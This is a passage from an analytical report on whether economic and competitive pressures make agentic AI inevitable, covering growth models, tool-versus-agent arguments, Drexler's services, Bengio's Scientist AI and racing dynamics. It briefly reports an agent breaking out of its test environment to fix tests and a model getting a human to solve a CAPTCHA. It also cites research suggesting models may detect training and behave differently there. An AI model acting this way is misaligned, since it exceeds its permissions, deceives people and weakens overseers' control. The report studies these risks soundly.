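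In Tool World, AI only assists people. Output $Y$ depends on physical capital $K$, the level of technology $A$ and the number of human workers $L$:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(A L)^{1-\alpha}$$

In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[A\,(L + \omega N)\right]^{1-\alpha}, \quad N = \chi K_C$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\omega$ is the number of human workers each agent can replace. Sytsma varies $\omega$ from 1 to 10 and sets $\alpha$ to 0.35. $K_C$ is computing capital, such as chips and data centres, and $\chi$ is the number of agents each unit of it can run.

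Suppose there are 100 workers and 20 agents, each as productive as three workers. Effective labour rises from 100 to 160. With $K$ and $A$ unchanged, output grows by a factor of $1.6^{0.65}$, an increase of about 36 per cent. With 300 agents, effective labour is 1,000 and output is about 4.5 times as high as with no agents.

Agents raise output, which lets the economy buy more computing capital and run more agents. Each year it spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing capital, whose price falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches 1 per cent of its 2025 level. At some point between 2026 and 2030, agents also become able to replicate themselves, and from then on each unit of computing capital supports more agents as computing gets cheaper. The human workforce, meanwhile, grows by less than 1 per cent a year in both worlds.

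Research raises $A$, though new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 per cent. In Agent World, each agent that does research produces at least as much as a human researcher, and possibly many times more.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of the uncertain values.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
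|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points, and twenty years of growth at the two median rates would make Agent World's output only about 1.65 times Tool World's, which is a better guide to a typical run.

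Tool World came out ahead in about 2 per cent of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. This happened when the economy could run few agents and the agents weren't much better than people. Tool World probably came out ahead only because Agent World's research equation leaves out the help tools give human researchers.

#### How much of the gap is built in

Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its human population. In his equations, tools raise output only by speeding up research, so an assistant that let every accountant work twice as fast would add nothing to Tool World's production. This is much of the reason twenty years of AI tools add only 3 per cent to output. The ranges also favour agents in research, since the weakest agent equals one human researcher while the best tool adds nine tenths of one.

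The model also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, so enough of them can do everything a human workforce does. Suppose instead that people had to do 30 per cent of the work on every product. If everyone moved to the work that agents couldn't do, effective labour could grow to at most $1/0.3$, or about 3.3 times its original level. With $K$ and $A$ unchanged, output could rise to only about 2.2 times its original level, no matter how many agents there were. Sytsma cites studies in which today's AI and human workers complement each other, and he says growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if that continued.

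He also assumes that developers have learned how to make agents do what people intend, and that neither unemployment nor political resistance slows the economy's adjustment. For these reasons, he describes the results as an upper bound on the potential benefits. The size of the gap depends most on $\chi$, the number of agents that a unit of computing capital can run. Sytsma varies $\chi$ a thousandfold and says there is no direct evidence for any figure in that range.

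The largest gains are also far removed from the products that companies sell today. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improves only slightly. Explosive growth occurs only in runs where they make up at least 90 per cent. In the model, the economic case for automating research almost completely is therefore much stronger than the case for having agents do a little of everything.

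Agents could add a lot to the economy without earning their developers much profit. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to customers. A developer can also earn a lot from an agent that adds little to total output, by taking business from a rival's tool. Sytsma models one economy without competing companies, so we can't tell from his results how much any developer would gain by building agents.

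### How much agency customers want

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, accepts part of the commercial argument. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she says goal-directed AI is valuable because a user can state an objective and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. A system without goals might do almost the same thinking, but somebody would have to decide what needed doing and ask for each piece.

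Grace objects that this pressure has a limit, because she expects the most profitable level of goal-directedness to be well short of the extreme. She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The simplest is a thermostat, and the next also controls the windows. The most extreme takes every useful opportunity to keep the room at that temperature, including upgrading the house and building a mining empire. A homeowner might pay for window control, but the mining empire would be a disaster. She says employers show a similar preference when they choose staff who follow rules predictably over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

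A couple who hire a wedding planner, for instance, want the planner to choose the flowers and book the musicians, but not to settle a family quarrel because it would make the seating easier. One reply is that people set these limits because most planners would handle a family quarrel badly. If a couple knew their planner was excellent with families and money too, they might ask for help with much more than the wedding. By this reasoning, customers will give agents broader assignments as agents become more capable.

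That seems right, but a broad assignment is different from a goal that a system pursues by any means. Someone can trust an accountant with all their finances and still expect the accountant to obey the law and ask before selling the house. Better agents would create demand for wider responsibilities and fewer approvals, but not for the mining empire. Grace adds that companies will probably still build more agency than is good for society, because they don't bear all the harm it causes.

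Agency can also lose its value when a system doesn't know exactly what its user wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can consider an unlimited number of candidates, but each represents its person slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter, people do better meeting just two candidates themselves. A tool that suggested candidates would leave the choice to the user, who knows what they like. This problem matters less when an agent fixes a software bug, because the tests capture most of what the user wants.

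None of this does much to weaken the case for agents as defined here, since planning a wedding and fixing a bug are both agentic tasks. But strong commercial demand for agents that complete assigned work is not evidence of demand for systems with open-ended goals of their own.

Grace also points out that an incentive can exist but be weak. She describes a possible future in which people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal, such as GPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and agents at least as goal-directed as people make up only a small part of the economy.

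### What agents earn for developers

Sales of coding agents are already too large to fit the first half of that description comfortably. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. In February 2026 the company put the product's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) at over $2.5 billion, more than twice the figure at the start of January. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* gives the whole company's run rate as $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18 per cent of it. Its share had been roughly 12 per cent in late 2025, according to a WIRED article quoted on the blog of IndiaNIC, a software company.

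By a rough estimate, Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of the growth in Anthropic's run rate in the first weeks of 2026. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it rose by about $5 billion in those weeks. Claude Code's run rate rose by at least $1.25 billion in the same period. Agents as a whole probably contributed more, because other companies pay to use Anthropic's models in the agents they build. But some programmers use Claude Code for help with work they still do themselves.

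Anthropic's revenue run rate reached about $30 billion by March, while OpenAI's rose from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion in February. Sacra attributes Anthropic's faster growth to coding and agents, which use far more tokens than chat. These are an outside firm's estimates. Anthropic was also smaller and relied more on increased spending by existing business customers, while OpenAI reached more consumers. Because OpenAI sells agents too, including Codex, comparing the two companies doesn't show how much agents alone are worth.

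Developers that charge by the token have a reason to favour agents whether or not the results are good, because they earn money from failed attempts as well as successful ones. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so one task can use many times as many tokens as one answer. The developer also has to pay for the computing. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.9 billion, or about 55 per cent of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

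Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion. Financial Express explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, or 4 per cent of revenue, compared with 184 per cent a year earlier. A company whose revenue depends heavily on agents therefore came close to covering its costs, although these totals combine chat with agents and so don't show that agents are profitable by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

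Developers' stated plans are consistent with the sales figures. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI development has increasingly moved towards agents that accept general instructions and carry out complex plans. OpenAI has described five stages of AI development, including systems that can act on a user's behalf for several days (Stage 3) and systems that can do the work of an entire organisation (Stage 5). Companies have reasons to describe ambitious plans to investors, so these plans are better evidence of what companies think will attract money than of what customers will buy.

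### What customers get back

Customers' results are less impressive. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. If agents were worth much more to customers than tools, one might expect that share to have risen as more companies adopted them.

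The figures don't necessarily mean that agents are worthless. Companies have to connect agents to their systems and reorganise the work, so the costs come before the savings. Competition can then force them to pass the savings on to customers. The effects may also have grown at companies that already had one, which a flat share would not show. These possibilities could explain why evidence of agents' value is missing, but they don't supply that evidence. Results from programming, where agents have advanced furthest, suggest another reason for the figures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases, so a company may pay for many more tokens without having much more to sell.

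Revenue from agents could therefore fall if customers stop experimenting and demand a return. For now, developers get paid for the experiments, and their income determines what they build next. A customer with poor results may also conclude that it needs a more capable agent. That would increase the pressure to improve agents, at least until enough customers gave up.

Part of the incentive to build agents doesn't depend on outside customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI systems improve their successors, and the company tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus has to warn investors of risks, so the claim may overstate the danger to the business. But the plan concerns research, where agents matter most in Sytsma's model. A developer that believed agents could speed up its own research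 would have a reason to build them even if every customer wanted only a tool.

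## Whether useful AI can be built without agency

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could get most of what they wanted from advanced AI without building agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between AI that works as a tool and AI that acts as an agent.

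His main example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. The longer passage that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action $a$ would do most to raise some quantity $P$, given the data $D$:

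$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[P \mid a, D]$$

A tool then explains $a^*$, its likely effects and the alternatives to the user, while an agent carries out $a^*$. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that people should expect the same of AI as general as a human mind.

This separation also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, because anyone who has the tool can write a program that acts on its results. But the separation doesn't work for agentic tasks. Google Maps can work out a whole route before the driver sets off, but nobody can work out every step of a bug fix before starting it. A tool can still help by proposing one action at a time, but a person then has to take part in every step.

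Advice can also have much the same effects as action if enough people follow it without thinking. Gwern points out that drivers in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

### Whether acting makes a system learn better

Gwern's economic argument for agents is about speed and labour costs. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from.

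Suppose the lunch box company knows only that a new lid warps at some temperature within a 100-degree range, and wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Engineers who fix all their tests in advance need about 1,000 of them. If they instead choose each test after seeing the previous result, they can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so ten tests are enough. In simple problems like this, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

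Gwern finds similar advantages in choosing which parts of an input to process, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional level to superhuman and let it explore positions that never appeared in the records. A robot arm trained only on random movements may never encounter a successful grip. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on their data gets no examples of what happens after one.

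Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares the best possible systems, not the best ones a developer can build with limited computing, and Gwern accepts that training an agent can take much more computing.

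Most of Gwern's examples concern how a system learns, and a system that acts while it learns doesn't have to act when people use it. AlphaGo's actions in training were moves in simulated games, and the finished program could suggest moves to a person. Some of the examples hardly involve agency. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, as a kind of action, but language models use attention to predict text, which isn't an agentic task by the definition used here.

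The argument is much harder to answer when learning requires experiments in the outside world. If the company wants to know which advertisements parents respond to, someone has to run some. An AI system that can't run them itself can learn only as fast as people run them.

### Whether a tool would recommend becoming an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a good enough tool AI would recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI, which may be better at the work than anyone else. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could happen only as a side effect, or the plan could ensure that people keep consulting the tool and following its advice.

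People often reply that a system able to devise such a plan would already be an agent. This is true if devising plans is enough for agency, and Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions may be an agentic planner. By the definition used here, though, an agent must also act, and a system that only prints a plan does not. The reply is mostly about what to call the system before anyone acts on the plan, and it gives no reason to think people would reject the plan.

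Commenters on Armstrong's essay raised more practical objections. One thought a tool would need knowledge of its own workings, which Google Maps lacks, before it could plan to change them. Another suggested telling the tool to do a finite job and then stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't prevent the tool from suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. When a commenter pressed him, he said the claim was certainly true in a toy example, but working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

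Current language models are trained on plenty of text about AI agents, so they can make this kind of recommendation. If the owner of a small shop asks one how to spend less time reordering stock, it may well suggest connecting an AI system to the ordering account. This could be good advice, so the model needs no hidden motive to give it. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each little step "seems like a good idea at the time". Such a series of small steps describes the problem better than a tool that schemes to free itself.

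### What happened with language models

Carlsmith argues that an agent may be the cheapest way to get a result, depending on the techniques developers have. For example, training one general system that can plan might cost less than building a separate system for every task. He adds that agency may be a by-product of sophistication. A network that learns a seemingly non-agentic task, such as predicting text, might start making and carrying out plans internally without anyone intending it.

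Useful AI may be possible without agency. Techniques change, and developers could invest in ones that don't produce agents. A system can also have an excellent model of the world without using it to act. Richens and colleagues proved that capable agents must have world models, but not that every system with a world model is an agent.

Language models test all these arguments because they began as text predictors. Gwern had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This gives the by-product argument some support. Much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal, so a network that predicts writing well has to be able to continue a written plan, though that is much easier than carrying it out.

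People then made the predictor into an agent, though not a good one, by running it in a loop with only a short program and some tools. Later models learned through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and their time horizons on METR's tests grew from minutes to hours. Better pretraining and more computing power also contributed, and METR's figures don't separate the three effects.

This evidence supports Gwern's learning argument fairly well, since training models by scoring their attempts took them far beyond what imitation had achieved. But the same kind of training improved models at mathematics, where the product is a written proof, so a developer can use it without selling a system that acts.

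Armstrong's scenario wasn't needed. No model had to recommend its own conversion, because programmers thought of it without help.

Carlsmith's point about techniques fits the history best. Once a developer has a general language model, it can turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools and training it further. The model is the most expensive part of both a non-agentic tool and an agent, so a company that sells one can cheaply add the other.

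The evidence that agency emerges as a by-product is mixed. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In both cases, people had given the model a task and a way to act. The incidents are good evidence that agents take steps nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that a system that only answers questions will become an agent by itself, especially since developers had to work hard to make their agents reliable.

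### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

If developers can turn general models into agents so easily, one alternative is to rely less on general models. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each do a bounded task with limited time and computing power, then return a result. Services would also develop new services. For example, one might prepare training data while others propose or test designs. AI could then improve almost automatically without any single agent having improvement as its goal.

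At the lunch box company, one service could collect rivals' prices and another could forecast sales. A third could propose several launch plans, and a fourth could check them against the safety rules for children's products. The owner would choose a plan, and other services would publish the page and order the stock. In Drexler's view, services like these could cover nearly any task, including agentic ones. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important.

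This arrangement adds work at every handover between services. Someone has to specify what each service should deliver, and a forecast is useless if the planning service can't read it or isn't given its assumptions. If a person connects the services, the work moves at that person's speed. But a narrow service is easier to test than a general agent, and a small specialised model can be cheaper to run.

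Drexler expects the second effect to outweigh the first. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that narrow tools will come out ahead economically despite the benefits of agency. Developments since 2019 don't favour his view much, since one general model now translates, writes programs and searches the web. But agents often hand parts of their work to specialised software or to other agents, which is rather like what he described. Drexler argues about how AI could develop, but he doesn't compare an agent with a set of services on the same job.

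Developers could easily add a loop in which a program asks the planning service for the next step, sends that step to another service, and returns the result to the planner. Carlsmith's example of four systems that together replace a chief executive works this way. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who could build safe systems from such parts could probably use the same methods to build dangerous ones. It doesn't treat this as an objection to Drexler in particular, because the danger seems to exist whatever developers build.

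### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues make a more technical proposal for AI with no goals of its own in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain what it has observed and assigns each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. The inference machine is stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one question to the next.

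*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio's proposal doesn't define how much of the world the model should cover, so it may have to include people's social and mental lives. Many commercial uses would require this. For example, a system can't forecast sales of a children's lunch box from the laws of physics.

#### How it would answer a question

LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, is developing the design. Its central component is now a single Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and it outputs 0.05. Language models also calculate probabilities, but they do so for which words come next, so someone who asks one whether a statement is true gets the answer a person would be likely to write.

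LawZero wants to avoid this by changing how it presents the training data. It presents verified measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something, with details such as who, where and when. The Predictor then has to find the facts that best explain why people said these things. Bengio gave an example to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes interviews about global problems. If many people said the Earth was flat, the system would compare the possibility that they were right with the possibility that they shared a false belief, and all its other information about the planet would favour the second explanation.

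Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the target of the training as a formula:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$Q$ is the Predictor's answer about statement $y$ in context $x$. $P_0$ is a prior, a set of probabilities, chosen before the system sees any data, for how the world might be. $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples. The right-hand side is what a perfect reasoner would believe after updating that prior on the data. That belief can still be wrong if the data are poor.

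Before the system releases an answer, it checks whether doing so could cause a harm that its designers have specified. If $h_1$ is the probability of that harm when it answers and $h_0$ the probability when it doesn't, it withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{h_1}{1-h_1} - \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} \geq \alpha$$

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that answering would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 2 per cent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 21, and the left-hand side would be about 3. A threshold $\alpha$ of 0.7, which allows the odds to double at most, would block the answer.

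#### Why it might have no goals

An accurate predictor could still have goals, and might influence events to make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To prevent this, LawZero requires that nothing in training reward a Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers can record later events and use them in a new training run, but not to favour predictors whose answers had some preferred effect.

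This rule excludes the kind of reinforcement learning that helped turn language models into capable agents, along with some of what Gwern says makes agents learn better. A Scientist AI could predict what an experiment would show, but it couldn't learn by running experiments and collecting rewards.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm above an acceptable level even with the check in place:

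$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups whose members fit the training objective about equally well, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training has favoured any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

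Those figures are invented, and the value of the proof depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many wrong answers that fit together, which random errors almost never do. They argue that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. A sceptic can accept the proof and still doubt the second claim. Perhaps networks that predict well tend to develop some internal planning because it helps them predict, as in Carlsmith's by-product argument. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and have to assume that the effect stays within bounds.

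The proof also doesn't cover people misusing honest answers, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

#### What LawZero has produced

LawZero's published results are mostly theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's research page lists the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment, but no trained Predictor.

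The experiment used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and after seeing some examples they could learn to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise afterwards, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. This matters for any safety method that assumes models behave the same way in and out of training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

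Lack of money is one reason progress may be slow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, wrote in a summary that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while building a model to match the leading ones would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip maker Nvidia and said it would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

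None of this work measures how accurate, fast or cheap a Scientist AI would be compared with an agent. LawZero expects a Scientist AI to help researchers with forecasts and hypotheses, and to act as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. These jobs suit a system that only estimates probabilities. Ordinary office work, such as answering customers, would need extra software to turn those estimates into replies.

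Careful answers would probably take more computing with this design. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over several possible explanations, which should be more reliable. The safety check requires two further estimates. If all three estimates average over 20 explanations, one answer takes 60 evaluations instead of one. Users would also get no answer to some questions. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

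Bengio thinks his approach need not cost more, since it can reuse today's data, networks and training methods. He thinks it might even be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were competing too hard to consider a different approach. He has since published the mathematics, so his first explanation no longer applies.

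#### Turning the Predictor into an agent

A user could make an agent from the Predictor without retraining it. Bengio himself explains how. For each possible action, a program asks how likely it is to achieve the user's goal $G$ and how likely it is to cause a harm $H$. It then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q(G \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(H \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) < \epsilon$$

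Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the program takes action $a$, and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and queries the Predictor again. It would be an agent that needs a lot of computation. If it considered 50 actions at each of 30 steps, it would send the Predictor 3,000 queries, while a language model that proposes one action at a time might need 30 calls.

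Such a program would also tend to find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 1,000 as safe. Someone who asks about a single harmful action will almost certainly get the right warning. A program that considers 1,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one rated safe, if the errors are independent. It will choose that action if the action scores well on the goal. Bengio proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject questions it can't answer reliably.

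Bengio is now designing an agentic Scientist AI and hopes it will have the same kind of guarantees. The proof he and his colleagues published covers only the Predictor, and they say the safety of agents built on it is a separate matter. According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to the original design was that the world wants agents. With his new plan, Bengio largely accepts this.

### The bounded tools of Aguirre and Tegmark

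The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, two of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, want developers to build useful AI with limits on what it can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build AI with one or two of these properties. Tegmark recommends AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals.

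They use "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky did. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, so it could count as a bounded tool even though it is an agent by the definition used here. Bounded tools could therefore do some agentic tasks, as well as work like translation and predicting protein shapes, but they would not cover jobs that require all three properties, such as running a whole product launch.

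Customers might give up nothing by using a bounded tool for a narrow job. A program made to predict protein shapes can be faster and cheaper than a general agent that has to work out how to predict them. The losses would come in work that crosses several fields, where a company would have to buy several tools and pay someone to connect them. Aguirre and Tegmark argue from examples of useful tools and don't report trials comparing a bounded tool with an agent on the same job.

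The exposure scores from 2023 give a very rough idea of what one kind of bounded tool, a language model in a chat window, would leave undone. In the human ratings, about two thirds of the exposure depended on additional software. That share overstates what depends on agents, and a language model in a chat window can do much more now.

Putting a bounded tool in a loop makes it an agent only if autonomy was the one property its developer left out. A protein predictor in a loop still only predicts proteins, although a general agent could use it. A chat model that is already general and intelligent becomes autonomous as soon as someone puts it in a loop and connects it to other software. A developer can watch for this and cut off customers who do it if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

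## Whether the development of agents could be avoided

Even a developer that wants to sell only tools can end up supplying agents, because a customer can put a general model in a loop. Its rivals can also earn money from agents and spend it on better models. Many people conclude that agentic AI is unavoidable, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that agents are a central aim of AI development now, and others that agents will remain one as long as today's incentives last. The strongest claim is that nothing could prevent companies from building them. The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. In 1970, for example, most petrol contained lead, and the market alone might have kept it that way for decades, but governments phased it out.

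Agents are a central aim of the leading companies. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announces "agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities", and Anthropic earns a large share of its revenue from coding agents. They aren't the only aim, since OpenAI also released an image generator in November 2026.

Agents will probably remain a central aim of AI development under present incentives, because developers would still want them for their own research even if disappointed customers stopped paying for them.

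### The argument from competition

The strongest claim needs an argument of its own, which usually runs like this:

1. Agents earn more than tools.
2. The company that develops an agent keeps enough of the gain to make the work worthwhile.
3. If one company refuses to build agents, a rival takes its place.
4. No law, liability rule or agreement will bind every company that could build them.

If all four premises are true, somebody will build agents whatever any one company decides. The evidence on prices and wages supports the first premise for programming, but the premise remains uncertain for much other work. The other three premises matter more here, because if any of them is false, agents could be extremely valuable and still avoidable.

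### How much of the gain developers keep

Agents are getting cheaper quickly, so customers receive much of the benefit. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less per token than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also claims that the new model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of the cost. If customers' bills fall that much on other work too, OpenAI has to sell more than three times as many tasks to earn the same revenue.

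Developers also gain by using their own agents. Anthropic has been replacing outside software with programs it writes itself, partly for security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported. The fall reflects investors' fears and doesn't measure how much software Anthropic has replaced.

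The second premise therefore looks true for now, mainly because developers and their investors expect large gains later. Fierce price competition could make it false. That would slow development but might not stop it, since governments and companies with other income could still fund it.

### Whether a rival would take over

OpenAI has briefly tried slowing down alone. It suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so no rival had pushed it out of the market. An 11-day pause is too short to test what would happen to a company that gave up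 agents permanently.

Competition can also spread caution. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race. If he is right, each developer helps create the pressure it cites as its reason for continuing.

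#### Competition between countries

Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This argument applies the third premise to countries instead of companies, holding that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Chinese developers therefore avoid about half of the potential gap by learning from American models, published methods and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader.

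If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk adds that the revenue American companies lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise expect domestic limits to slow China, which would have less to copy or steal.

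Both analyses concern the most capable models, and they apply poorly to a ban on agents. A country that stopped selling agents but kept publishing or selling general models would still give its rivals most of what they need to build agents, since they could add the loop, the tools and some further training themselves.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create the same problem within a country because the developer can't recall the copies. One agent model, Kimi K2.5, is already available this way. A ban today could not stop people from building agents with models already released, but it could still affect future models. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and specialised chips, so governments can find the companies that do it much more easily than the people who download the result.

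#### When racing is a mistake

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) questions whether developers are in an arms race. An ordinary arms race rewards the winner, but if the winner of an AI race is likely to build something that kills everyone, racing is in nobody's interest, even if others race.

A simple inequality makes the point more exact. Suppose a company loses $\ell$ if it stays out while a rival builds a dangerous kind of agent. If it joins in, it adds $\Delta p$ to the probability of a disaster that would cost it $D$. Staying out is better, even though the rival continues, when

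$$\Delta p \times D > \ell$$

If falling behind costs $100 billion and the company's owners would count the disaster as a $10 trillion loss, they should stay out if their own entry raises the probability of disaster by more than one percentage point. The same calculation doesn't justify abandoning an agent that issues refunds, because its failures cost far less.

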